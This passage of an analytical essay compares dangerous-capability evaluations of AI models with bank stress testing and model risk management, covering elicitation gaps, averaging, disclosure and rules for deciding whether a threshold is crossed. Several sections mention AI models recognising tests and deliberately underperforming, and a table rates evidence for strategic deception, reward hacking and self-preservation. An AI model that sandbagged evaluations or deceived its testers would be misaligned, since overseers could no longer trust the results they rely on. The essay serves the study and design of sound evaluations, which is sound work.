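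| Property | Published rating | Strict rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralization (same ratings for each) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
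| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Every property's label differs between the strict and generous ratings, but only the label for situational awareness (an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) changes direction. Situational awareness is also the only property for which stricter rating leads to a firmer conclusion. Under the review's rules, this can happen only if the strict rater dismisses the two main studies that found situational awareness but keeps a high rating for the strongest study that did not.

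Uuk and colleagues filled in the strict and generous columns without using new raters. They worked out what strict and generous raters might decide, with help from an AI model, and two members of the team reviewed the results. The table is therefore an informed estimate of the possible range and provides little evidence of how much real experts would disagree.

The generous column is also hard to reproduce from the published ratings. Agency would become highly plausible if one study's rating improved from caution to reasonable on one question. A single improvement of the same kind would also make reward hacking highly plausible, but it stays at weakly plausible in the table. Strategic deception reaches highly plausible even though one study found weak evidence against it, and the stated rules appear to forbid that rating in such a case.

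Uuk and colleagues varied how strictly raters judged the studies, but not the rules for combining the ratings. Under their rules, a study counts as speculative if one of its three ratings is "insufficient", however good the other two are. Averaging the three ratings would keep more of the evidence.

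## How do banks and their supervisors handle results that depend on the model?

Bank supervisors dealt with results that depend on the method long before AI evaluators did. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as how much a bank would lose in a recession. Competent analysts can build different models of the same bank and get different estimates. The choice of model matters because supervisors use these estimates to decide how much capital a bank needs. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

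### A stress test step by step

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. US supervisors first ran one on the largest banks in 2009, during the global financial crisis. The results forced a handful of banks to raise capital and eased the worst fears in the markets, according to *Stress Testing*, the 2024 testimony to Congress by Feldberg, who was an analyst at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, during the first test. The Federal Reserve has since made the test a regular exercise.

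The test begins with an invented recession, called a scenario. The table shows part of the scenarios the Federal Reserve (2026) used in its last two tests.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Rises 5.9 points to 10% | Rises 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | Falls 7.8% | Falls 4.6% |
| House prices | Fall 33% | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% | Fall 39% |
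| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | Falls 3.3 points to 1.0% | Falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Share prices | Fall 50% | Fall 58% |

The Federal Reserve then uses models to estimate each bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters. A loss model might estimate how many credit card borrowers stop paying when unemployment reaches 10%. A revenue model projects the interest and fees that the bank would still earn. Leaving out taxes, dividends and changes in the value of securities, the projected capital ratio is

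capital ratio = (starting capital + revenue − expenses − losses) / risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. The main ratio uses common equity tier 1 capital, which consists mostly of shareholders' money.

The last step is to compare the lowest projected ratio with the legal minimum of 4.5%. In the 2026 test, 32 large banks together lost nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7% by the end of the nine quarters. Every bank stayed above the minimum.

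The recovery shows that projected revenue and other gains almost offset the losses. The result is a small difference between two large amounts, so a modest error in either can change it a lot.

The Federal Reserve also uses the test to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold in normal times. The buffer roughly equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus some planned dividends, and it cannot be less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. The table shows how its capital requirement would depend on the models, leaving out dividends and the surcharge on the largest banks.

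| Models | Losses | Revenue after expenses | Lowest ratio | Buffer | Minimum plus buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | $60 billion | $40 billion | 10.0% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 20% higher losses | $72 billion | $40 billion | 8.8% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| 20% higher losses and 10% lower revenue | $72 billion | $36 billion | 8.4% | 3.6% | 8.1% |

The bank stays far above 4.5% in every row, so the conclusion that it would survive does not depend on the choice between these models. But its requirement rises from 7.0% to 8.1%, or $11 billion of extra capital. Because of the floor, some differences between models do not change the requirement. In the original models the ratio fell by only 2 points, so a slightly more pessimistic loss model would not have raised the requirement.

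Besides choosing the models, supervisors decide how severe the recession is, how many scenarios to run and how long each one lasts. The European Central Bank's scenarios last three years and the Bank of England's last five. Both use judgment to turn the result into a capital requirement, while the Federal Reserve uses a formula.

These choices make it hard to compare one year's result with another's. The 1.6-point fall in 2026 was smaller than in recent years, but the scenario, the banks' finances and the list of banks had all changed. The Federal Reserve reports that loan losses rose because banks had lent about 10% more and some parts of the scenario were harsher. The smaller fall in interest rates reduced the projected gains on bonds, which rise in value when rates fall, but increased the interest that banks would earn.

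Projected interest income also rose because the models assume that a bank with higher recent income will earn more in a recession. That assumption is reasonable if the income comes from a stable business, but it could make banks look too safe at the end of a lending boom, when income is high partly because they have made risky loans.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how the type of test can matter. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. Some critics argued that the Federal Reserve should have included the bank in its stress test, with a scenario of rising rates. Feldberg cites an analysis by Covas, of the banking industry's Bank Policy Institute, which found that such a test would not necessarily have required more capital. Higher rates would also have raised the bank's projected interest income, partly offsetting its losses.

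A different calculation clearly showed the risk. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has a standard that measures how a change in interest rates would affect the total value of a bank's assets and debts. A bank is an outlier if the loss exceeds 15% of its main capital. Silicon Valley Bank's own estimate of the loss from a 2-percentage-point rise in rates was 22% of this value in 2020 and 35% in 2021. These figures are not directly comparable with the 15% limit, which is a share of capital, but Feldberg has no doubt that the bank would have exceeded it. US regulators never adopted the standard.

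### Managing model risk

Banks use thousands of estimates like these, for example to price investments and approve loans. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, set out how banks should manage the resulting risks in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also called SR 11-7. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. This covers sound models used for the wrong purpose as well as models with mistakes in them.

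The regulators' main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These people need expertise, influence within the bank, and no stake in the model's approval. The regulators warned that a model's users tend to challenge it one-sidedly, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

Validation, which means checking that a model works as intended, had three parts in this guidance: examining the model's design and assumptions, monitoring the model after the bank started using it, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened.

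As part of examining a model's design, validators do sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs slightly and check whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. The regulators noted that changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. They also recommended testing extreme values to find the conditions in which a model stops working. Managers were supposed to plan how to respond to the results, for example by relying less on an unstable model or limiting its use.

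Banks also benchmark the model, which means comparing it with a competing one. A disagreement does not show which model is wrong, so the bank has to investigate the cause. Agreement is evidence for the model, but the regulators warned banks not to be too reassured by it.

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Banks commonly use it to check value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If that share is 1%, the bank should see two or three days with larger losses in a year of 250 trading days. If these bad days occur independently, a correct model would produce ten or more in fewer than one year in 1,000. Validators should also check whether the bad days cluster, since a model can produce the right number over a year and still fail during a crisis.

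Back-testing is much harder for a stress test. A trading model can be checked against a new outcome every day, but severe recessions are rare, and banks and their customers change between them. The regulators suggested testing long-range models over shorter periods as well. That can reveal some errors, but a model that predicts loan losses well in ordinary years may still be wrong about a recession.

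The regulators accepted that no amount of validation eliminates model risk. They suggested that banks report a range of results instead of one number, or make cautious adjustments. But they warned that an adjustment that looks cautious may not be. If a model underestimates how bad the worst outcomes are, using the worst outcome it predicts could still leave the bank short of capital.

### The guidance of April 2026

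On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced this document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but removed much of the specific advice.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Banks should use it where appropriate and repeat it periodically | Does not appear by name, but testing may include comparing alternative assumptions and methods |
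| Uncertainty | Ranges can be more useful than single estimates | The word appears once, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose |
| Competing models | Benchmarking is part of regular monitoring | Benchmarking is one way to assess a model's design |
| Outcome checks | Detailed advice, including on back-testing | Shorter advice, with back-testing as one option |
| Independence | Validators should generally not build or use the model | Challengers need enough independence to be objective, but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
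| Frequency | Banks should review each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |

A bank could now follow the new guidance closely without ever varying an input or reporting a range, though it could still do everything the old guidance recommended. The regulators still list a model's assumptions as a source of risk and advise banks to communicate its limitations. The new guidance does not create enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

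The regulators argue that practices should fit each bank's size and the importance of each model. Detailed checks on a minor model may cost more than they are worth, which is a good reason to let banks skip sensitivity analysis for such models, but not for models that determine how much capital a large bank holds.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, but still covers other kinds of AI. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, said that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

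### How much do accepted models disagree?

Banks hold different investments, so comparing the risk estimates for their own portfolios does not show how much their models differ. The Basel Committee therefore asked fifteen internationally active banks to use their own models to estimate the risk of the same imaginary portfolios. In its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, published in January 2013, the Committee reported that the estimates varied significantly, and so did the amounts of capital they implied.

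A further exercise later that year included more complex portfolios, and the Basel Committee found that disagreement typically increased with complexity. According to Investment Executive, a financial news outlet, the committee again identified modelling choices as a significant cause. The committee cautioned that imaginary portfolios show only how much results could vary. The actual variation may be smaller if banks hold mostly simple investments.

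Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, a Federal Reserve working paper, measured disagreement between methods instead of between banks. They applied six ways of estimating value-at-risk to the same investments on the same days. Their measure, the risk ratio, is

risk ratio = highest forecast / lowest forecast

A ratio of 1 means that all the methods agree. Macrosynergy's *How statistical risk models increase financial crisis risk* quotes the paper's average ratio across all the shares and days as 2.26, and its highest as 71.4. At the average ratio, a bank that set aside capital in proportion to the forecast would hold $100 million under one method and $226 million under another.

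The journal version of *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) reports that disagreement between risk models was typically negligible in calm periods and rose significantly when markets were in distress.

This can happen when methods use different amounts of past data. Suppose the typical daily movement in a share price has been 1% for years and then jumps to 3% for 20 days. A method that uses the last 20 days gives an estimate of 3%, while one that uses the last 1,000 days gives about 1.1%, because 980 of those days were calm. Both methods gave the same estimate before the jump, so a bank that compared them in a calm year would have concluded that the choice did not matter.

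An article on VoxEU, an economics website, explains why such comparisons are useful alongside back-testing, which checks each model against outcomes but does not effectively compare models with one another. Several models can pass and still give very different forecasts for tomorrow. If regulators and banks have accepted all of them, each forecast is a reasonable candidate.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of model risk. It depends on which methods are compared, and adding one can raise it but never lower it. Even good methods would disagree somewhat because each works from limited data. A low ratio also does not show that the forecasts are right, because all the methods could make the same mistake.

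### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A serious mistake can also go unnoticed when a supervisor uses only one model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to investors. Congress required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to run stress tests on them. The results from 2002 to 2008 indicated that both companies had plenty of capital, but the government had to take control of them in September 2008.

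Feldberg quotes an analysis by three Federal Reserve economists, Frame, Gerardi and Willen. They found that OFHEO never updated the model's estimates or added new variables in those years, despite well-documented changes in how lenders approved mortgages.

This can hide growing losses. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of ordinary mortgages default in a severe recession, compared with 8% of mortgages for which the lender never checked the borrower's income. If 5% of mortgages are unchecked, the overall default rate is 2.3%. If their share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 4.4%. A model without data on income checks would still predict 2.3%.

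Sensitivity analysis might not have revealed the problem, because validators can vary only the inputs that a model has. Back-testing could also have looked reassuring while house prices were rising, since borrowers who could not pay were often able to sell their homes. Someone had to notice that the loans had changed and ask whether the old model still applied. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a bank whose credit models did not keep up with lending practices could make costly decisions before any decline in the models' performance became visible.

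Frame, Gerardi and Willen suggest that OFHEO left the model unchanged partly because any important change would have been administratively cumbersome. The law required OFHEO to disclose the whole model, and it published every scenario, equation and parameter in the government's official journal.

They offer this only as a possible explanation, and disclosure was not the only constraint, since Feldberg points out that the law also made the main stress scenario inflexible. The case is strong evidence that a supervisor should update its model when lending changes, but weaker evidence that publishing the model prevents the supervisor from updating it.

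### Averaging results over two years

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised plans to publish more about its own stress test and to average the results. Its board voted 6–1 in favour (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed averaging in April 2025, to make capital requirements less volatile, and greater disclosure in October 2025. In February 2026, it kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026).

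*BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, describes the two final rules. Under one, the Federal Reserve will ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. The other sets each bank's buffer from the average of its last two annual tests, if it took part in both. Averaging starts in 2028, so that both results will come from models that the public has been able to comment on.

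The Federal Reserve expects these changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, with no material effect on the total. The arithmetic of averaging explains a reduction of this size. If xₜ is the result in year t, the change in the two-year average is

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

If yearly results vary independently around a stable level, this change is typically half the change from one year's result to the next.

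Averaging works less well when the change reflects a real increase in risk. Suppose a bank's projected fall in capital is 3 points for two years, then rises to 5 and stays there because the bank has started making riskier loans. The two-year average is 4 in the first year after the change and reaches 5 only in the second. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who cast the vote against the final rules, argued in a September 2025 speech that averaging would make the test less sensitive to emerging risks.

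Averaging also does not remove errors that affect both years, such as the model's omission of a risk. The lower volatility could make the requirement look more reliable than it is.

The Federal Reserve chose a more cautious way to combine results for banks with large trading businesses. It will test them against two hypothetical market shocks each year and count the larger loss. Averaging the two losses could hide a bank's weakness to one kind of shock if it did well under the other.

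### Does publishing the model weaken the test?

Banks had pressed for more disclosure for years. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more transparency and a greater say in the test, according to 鲍's Chinese-language article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Two of the groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, welcomed the final rules, arguing that public participation makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. Disclosure also lets outside experts look for mistakes in the model, which is a form of effective challenge.

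Critics worry that the comment process will make the Federal Reserve slow to change its models, as OFHEO was. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, argued that this had already begun when the Federal Reserve kept banks' old buffers in place. The Federal Reserve also left the models for the 2026 test largely unchanged while it collected comments. The delay may occur only once, as the new process is introduced. How quickly the Federal Reserve changes its models the next time banks take on a new kind of risk will be better evidence. Unlike OFHEO, it can at least choose a new scenario each year.

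Another worry is that banks will game the test. Suppose the published model predicts that two types of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but one would really lose 8%. The riskier type probably pays more interest, so a bank can switch to it and increase its profits without getting a worse test result. If many banks do the same, the banking system becomes more exposed to the risk that the model understates.

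Publishing scenarios in advance could make it easier for banks to game the test. The scenarios for the 2026 test were substantially similar to drafts from October 2025, and the test used banks' finances from the end of that year. In principle, a bank had about two months to adjust its portfolio, though the 2026 results did not affect its buffer. A supervisor can prevent such adjustments by measuring portfolios before it publishes the scenario.

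Banks may also copy the supervisor's model. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks imitate the Fed's methods instead of developing models that suit their own risks. A bank's model would then no longer be an independent check on the supervisor's, and their results could agree even though both models omitted the same risk.

There is less evidence of gaming and copying than these arguments might suggest. *Risk.net*'s commentary *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites a 2017 study by the Office of Financial Research, a US government body. At that time, the stress test included a moderate recession as well as a severe one. The study found an almost perfect linear relationship between banks' loan-loss rates in the two scenarios, so a bank's rate in one was enough to predict its rate in the other.

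The second scenario therefore provided little new information about loan losses. The researchers warned that such predictability could encourage banks to optimise for the test, but the relationship alone does not show that any bank did so. The results came from 2015 to 2017, before the Federal Reserve had published its full models, so keeping a model partly secret does not guarantee an unpredictable test.

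By 2024, the Federal Reserve was already unusually open. Of the seven jurisdictions Feldberg compared, only the United States published loss rates for specific asset types. He argued that further disclosure would make the test even more routine. The *Risk.net* commentary is more cautious. It accepts that greater transparency may not make banks complacent, but warns that outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did.

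One reason is that fewer banks now have to run their own tests. Originally, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run them, using its own models. Since the reforms of 2019, only the eight banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system have had to run them every year. The next group runs them every two years, and most banks with less than $250 billion are exempt. As a result, outsiders have fewer independent results to compare with the Federal Reserve's.

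Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have less reason to game the test, because a better result would no longer lower their requirements. But supervisors would have to rely more on their own judgment, which banks could find even harder to predict or dispute than a secret model.

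Supervisors could also look for gaming directly. Investors and lenders usually demand more interest on riskier loans, so unusually high interest on a type of loan can be a sign that the published model understates losses on those loans. If banks moved heavily into such loans after the model was published, that would be better evidence of gaming than a predictable test result.

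## Does the comparison with bank stress tests hold?

Several writers have applied lessons from bank supervision to AI, but mostly to regulation in general rather than to the choices behind a capability score. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* introduces eight case studies of how other fields test for risk, including one on banks by the law professor Kathryn Judge, *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*.

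Judge argues that a stress test's benefits depend on the conditions in which supervisors run it. Supervisors ran the 2009 test during a crisis, so they could base the scenario on problems the economy already had. Congress had also given the US Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that did badly and could not raise enough money from investors. Judge considers this critical to the test's rigor, because supervisors hesitate to reveal bad news about banks unless they can contain the consequences. AI developers may face a similar problem, since a developer without safeguards ready for a dangerous model has a reason to cut short its search for dangerous capabilities.

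Microsoft groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may serve more to give insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. This doesn't describe the Federal Reserve's test very well, because a formula turns its result into a capital requirement. The view also suits Microsoft's interests, since it sells AI. The company accepts that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

The 2008 financial crisis also showed the risk of letting those being tested pay for the test or know its contents. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies advised on the design of securities they then rated. Many top-rated securities turned out to be very risky. Similarly, a developer that pays its evaluator could press for a lenient test, and one that knows the tasks in advance could train its model to get a safe score. This is a good reason to keep the tasks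 secret, but not the token budget, scaffold or scoring rule, which outsiders need to judge the result.

Financial regulation has also served as a model for AI policy proposals. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would review AI models. He compared it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. AI companies would pay for the body, but each would probably have less influence over it than over an evaluator it hired directly.

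Two papers borrow from banking in more detail. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Under this proposal, developers would have to do more safety work on an AI model if it was powerful and widely connected, or if testers had spent little time on it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply model risk management to the AI agents that firms deploy. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System but give only their own views. They conclude that most of the procedures carry over to AI, but that capital has no equivalent. Neither paper tests its proposals on real AI systems.

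### Matching the parts

The matches in this table are not theirs, and neither are the parallels that follow unless they carry a name.

| Bank stress test | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, such as 10% unemployment | Threat and tasks, such as a criminal attacking a small company's network | Evaluators have to build tasks that represent the threat |
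| Models of losses and revenue | Elicitation and scoring | Bank models use a bank's records, while elicitation requires running the AI model |
| Lowest projected capital ratio | Success rate or time horizon | A capital ratio converts into money |
| Legal minimum of 4.5% | Capability threshold | Many capability thresholds contain no number |
| Capital buffer above the minimum | Alert threshold below the capability threshold | A buffer absorbs losses, while an alert only gives a warning |
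| Competing model | Independent evaluator | The independent evaluator may have less access than the developer |

A high capability score corresponds to a low capital ratio, since both are bad news. The alert threshold resembles a capital buffer because it leaves a margin before the main threshold. Under one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reaching the alert threshold means that an AI model may reach the main threshold before the next round of tests.

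Choosing a realistic scenario is not enough in either field. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) covers exercises well beyond banking, including US agencies' simulations of a pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19 and of a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. Such exercises have too often failed to improve readiness much. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it identified a real threat but the developer had no plan for responding.

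In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr explained that the Fed assessed the quality of banks' capital planning as well as their stress-test numbers. The AI equivalent would be for outsiders to examine how a developer runs its evaluations and who can dispute the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 0% on a related question because that company's policy mentioned nobody who could challenge management's decisions about risk.

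### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of test concern events too rare to provide much feedback. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) report in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If crisis years occurred independently, a supervisor who ran a test every year for 15 years would have about a 70% chance of seeing no crisis. They add that each crisis is unique in its details, so even a model that fits the last crisis may fail to predict the next one. AI evaluators have even less evidence to learn from, because severe harm from AI has no comparable historical record.

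But AI evaluators have one check that bank supervisors lack. Anyone with access to an older AI model can test it again with better elicitation, whereas nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis with a different loss model. Google's Project Zero did something similar when it retested GPT-4 Turbo with a better scaffold. Developers could repeat their old evaluations with newer scaffolds and larger budgets, then publish how much the scores rose. The results would show how large the developer's past elicitation gaps had been, though not how large the gap is for a new model.

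In both fields, a single number can trigger burdensome requirements, so the bank or developer being tested has reasons to prefer some test specifications to others. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics of the Federal Reserve's reforms claimed that banks had long tried to weaken the stress test so they could hold less capital. AI developers have more control over their tests than banks, because they often run the tests themselves.

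A developer may also want a high score on a programming benchmark, which helps to sell an AI model, but a low score on a hacking test, where a high one may delay the model's release. Outsiders can therefore compare the developer's effort on the two. If it used a larger token budget and a better scaffold for the programming benchmark, the hacking score probably understates what the model can do.

### Where the comparison fails

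A stress test projects losses on assets that a bank has already recorded. If customers owe a bank $100 billion on their credit cards, the bank can lose at most $100 billion on that debt, however severe the recession. An evaluator has no list of an AI model's abilities and no comparable upper limit. Mehta makes the related point that capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet, whose two sides must match, so auditors have nothing similar to check.

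The errors also behave differently. A loss model can be too pessimistic or too optimistic:

estimated loss = true loss + error

The error can be positive or negative. Weak elicitation pushes a capability score in only one direction:

measured success rate = best achievable success rate − elicitation gap

Apart from sampling error and scoring mistakes, an evaluation cannot overstate what an AI model can do. If several bank loss models have independent errors that average zero, combining them will usually bring the estimate closer to the truth. Combining several weak scaffolds does not help in the same way, because they all understate what the AI model can do.

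This contrast applies to elicitation but not to every choice in an evaluation. A lenient grader, a prompt that gives away part of the solution, or undetected cheating can make a score too high. Loss models can also err in the same direction, as they did when the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to account for riskier mortgages. But a supervisor has no general reason to expect every loss model to be too optimistic, whereas an evaluator should expect most scaffolds to perform worse than the best one.

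An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent to this in banking. A bank's managers can rearrange its investments before a test, but the new investments appear in its accounts. A model that deliberately underperforms may leave no clear record of what it held back. Independent evaluators might then all get the same low score, and their agreement would be misleading. Nagaraj and Lee recommend tests that closely resemble real use and that the developer keeps separate from its other work. Such tests are harder to recognise, but evaluators cannot be sure that the model has not recognised them.

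The two tests also lead to different remedies. A bank that is $10 billion short of capital can raise $10 billion. If an AI model scores 45% against a threshold of 40%, the developer cannot work out from the five-point difference how strong its safeguards need to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unresolved how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk.

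Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI safeguards cannot work like capital. Harms such as leaked data and stolen money have no common unit. Safeguards are not interchangeable, since more human review cannot replace a way of undoing damage. Some harms are also irreversible, and no reserve can recover a dataset once an attacker has copied it. They conclude that developers have to prevent such harms. This conclusion assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action, and it is weaker if reviewers sometimes can.

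Errors in an evaluation result are also harder to cover, because there is no equivalent of bank capital. A supervisor who suspects that a stress test underestimates losses by 20% can require enough extra capital to absorb the difference. An AI developer can lower its threshold to allow for error, which would make stronger safeguards more likely, but the lower threshold would not absorb any harm if those safeguards failed.

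### Which tools transfer

According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), banks and supervisors should each build their own models and run their stress tests at the same time. An AI developer and an independent evaluator could likewise choose their own elicitation methods before seeing each other's results. Disagreement would often be more informative than it is in banking. If the higher score is genuine and the difference is too large to be chance, whichever of them got the lower score missed some of the model's capability. They would learn less from agreement, because both might have used similar scaffolds.

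Independent validation also transfers, provided that the validators have enough access. Mehta proposes a measure of testing effort that takes this into account:

weighted hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The sum covers all the testers. Independence has a weight of up to 1. Access has a weight of 1.0 for testers who have the AI model's weights and other internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those with a higher usage limit, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. If two teams were fully independent, 1,000 hours with ordinary access would count as 200 weighted hours for one, and 300 hours with fine-tuning access would count as 210 for the other.

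Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. The larger weakness is that hours measure effort rather than success, so a team could reach a high total with a scaffold that never worked. The measure would be more useful alongside evidence that the team's methods can recover a known hidden ability.

Validators also need the power to act, which Nagaraj and Lee say includes the authority to block an AI model's release. Nagaraj and Lee advise testers to focus on attacks that cost little relative to the harm they cause, rather than on the most extreme attacks. For a capability evaluation, this would favour including scaffolds and budgets that many attackers could afford. Evaluators would still need to test more expensive setups if the threat included governments.

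Bank rules also limit how much a bank can benefit from using its own models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models must count at least 72.5% of the amount a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $1,000 billion and the bank's models give $600 billion, the bank must count $725 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers publish two figures for how much harm an AI model could spread, their own and a standard one.

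Developers could do the same with capability scores by publishing the result from a standard scaffold and budget beside the result from their own. The standard result could not be treated as an upper limit on what the AI model can do, because the standard scaffold might suit the model badly. But any genuine success with it would be evidence of the capability, even if the developer's own method had failed.

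Reverse stress testing starts with a bank's failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. The Systemic Risk Centre wants supervisors to use it more. Nagaraj and Lee consider it especially important for AI because nobody can list every dangerous scenario in advance. An evaluator could start from the capability threshold and ask which changes would take the AI model across it. A specification curve shows which of the specifications already tested do so, but the evaluator could also look for new ones.

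Evaluators can also adopt, with little change, the practice of varying a model's inputs and documenting the effect. The AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist already calls for part of this. The documentation would need regular updates. Mehta notes that AI capabilities change over weeks or a few quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a new validation whenever the underlying AI model changes.

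Averaging needs the most care in this comparison. The Federal Reserve plans to average two years of stress test results to make capital requirements steadier. If evaluators did the same for an AI model that scored 10% and a successor that scored 50%, the average of 30% would fall below a 40% threshold that the successor had exceeded.

Averaging over elicitation methods can cause a similar mistake. Suppose three teams test the same AI model and get success rates of 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 25%, but if the highest result is genuine, an attacker who found the third team's method could expect to succeed far more often. Averaging is still appropriate for repeated attempts under one specification, where the differences come from chance.

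## What should a decision rest on when defensible choices disagree?

A developer has to decide whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold even when the results fall on both sides of it. In the invented example with eight specifications, the threshold was 40% and the true success rates were 20%, 24%, 28%, 32%, 32%, 44%, 48% and 68%. Four simple rules for making a decision from these results give different answers.

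| Rule | Result | Has the AI model reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One specification fixed in advance | Between 20% and 68% | Depends on the specification |
| Median | 32% | No |
| Mean | 37% | No |
| Maximum | 68% | Yes |

### Four rules

Fixing one specification in advance stops evaluators from looking at several results and reporting the one they like. It also makes AI models easier to compare over time. But evaluators still have to choose the specification, and two developers who both follow this rule can get different results. Under strict scoring, a developer who registers scaffold A and the low budget will get 20%, while one who registers scaffold B and the high budget will get 48%.

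A specification can also be out of date by the time of the test. Anthropic accepts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that an AI model has passed a threshold. Evaluators can partly avoid this by registering a procedure, such as raising the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

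The median ignores extreme results, which is useful when they are probably mistakes. If five people grade the same attempts and one misreads the instructions, the median grade will hardly change. With elicitation, however, the extreme result may be the one that matters. The median in the example would still be 32% if the AI model succeeded every time with scaffold B, the high budget and lenient scoring.

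The mean works well when the evaluator knows how common each specification is among real attackers. Suppose strict scoring is correct, 70% of attackers would use scaffold A with the low budget, and 30% would use scaffold B with the high budget. Their average success rate would be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 48%, or about 28%, which the evaluator could use to estimate how many attacks would succeed. The average is less helpful if a single success would be a catastrophe, because the better-equipped attackers would succeed 48% of the time.

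Evaluators rarely know these proportions, and a simple mean depends on which specifications they list. Adding two more scaffolds that perform the same as B would raise the mean from 37% to 40.5%, which is above the threshold, even though the AI model would not have changed.

The maximum suits elicitation because weak elicitation lowers a score and an attacker can use whichever method works best. Its main weakness is that luck can also produce a high score. Suppose the true success rate is 30% under all eight specifications and the evaluator makes 25 attempts with each. The highest of the eight observed rates will average about 43%. The evaluator can correct for this by repeating the highest-scoring specification with new attempts on new tasks. Repetition won't help if the scoring rule is too lenient, because the same kinds of wrong answer will pass again.

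Using the maximum also gives developers a reason to limit elicitation, because trying another scaffold can raise the result but never lower it. A policy that uses the maximum therefore needs to require a minimum amount of elicitation.

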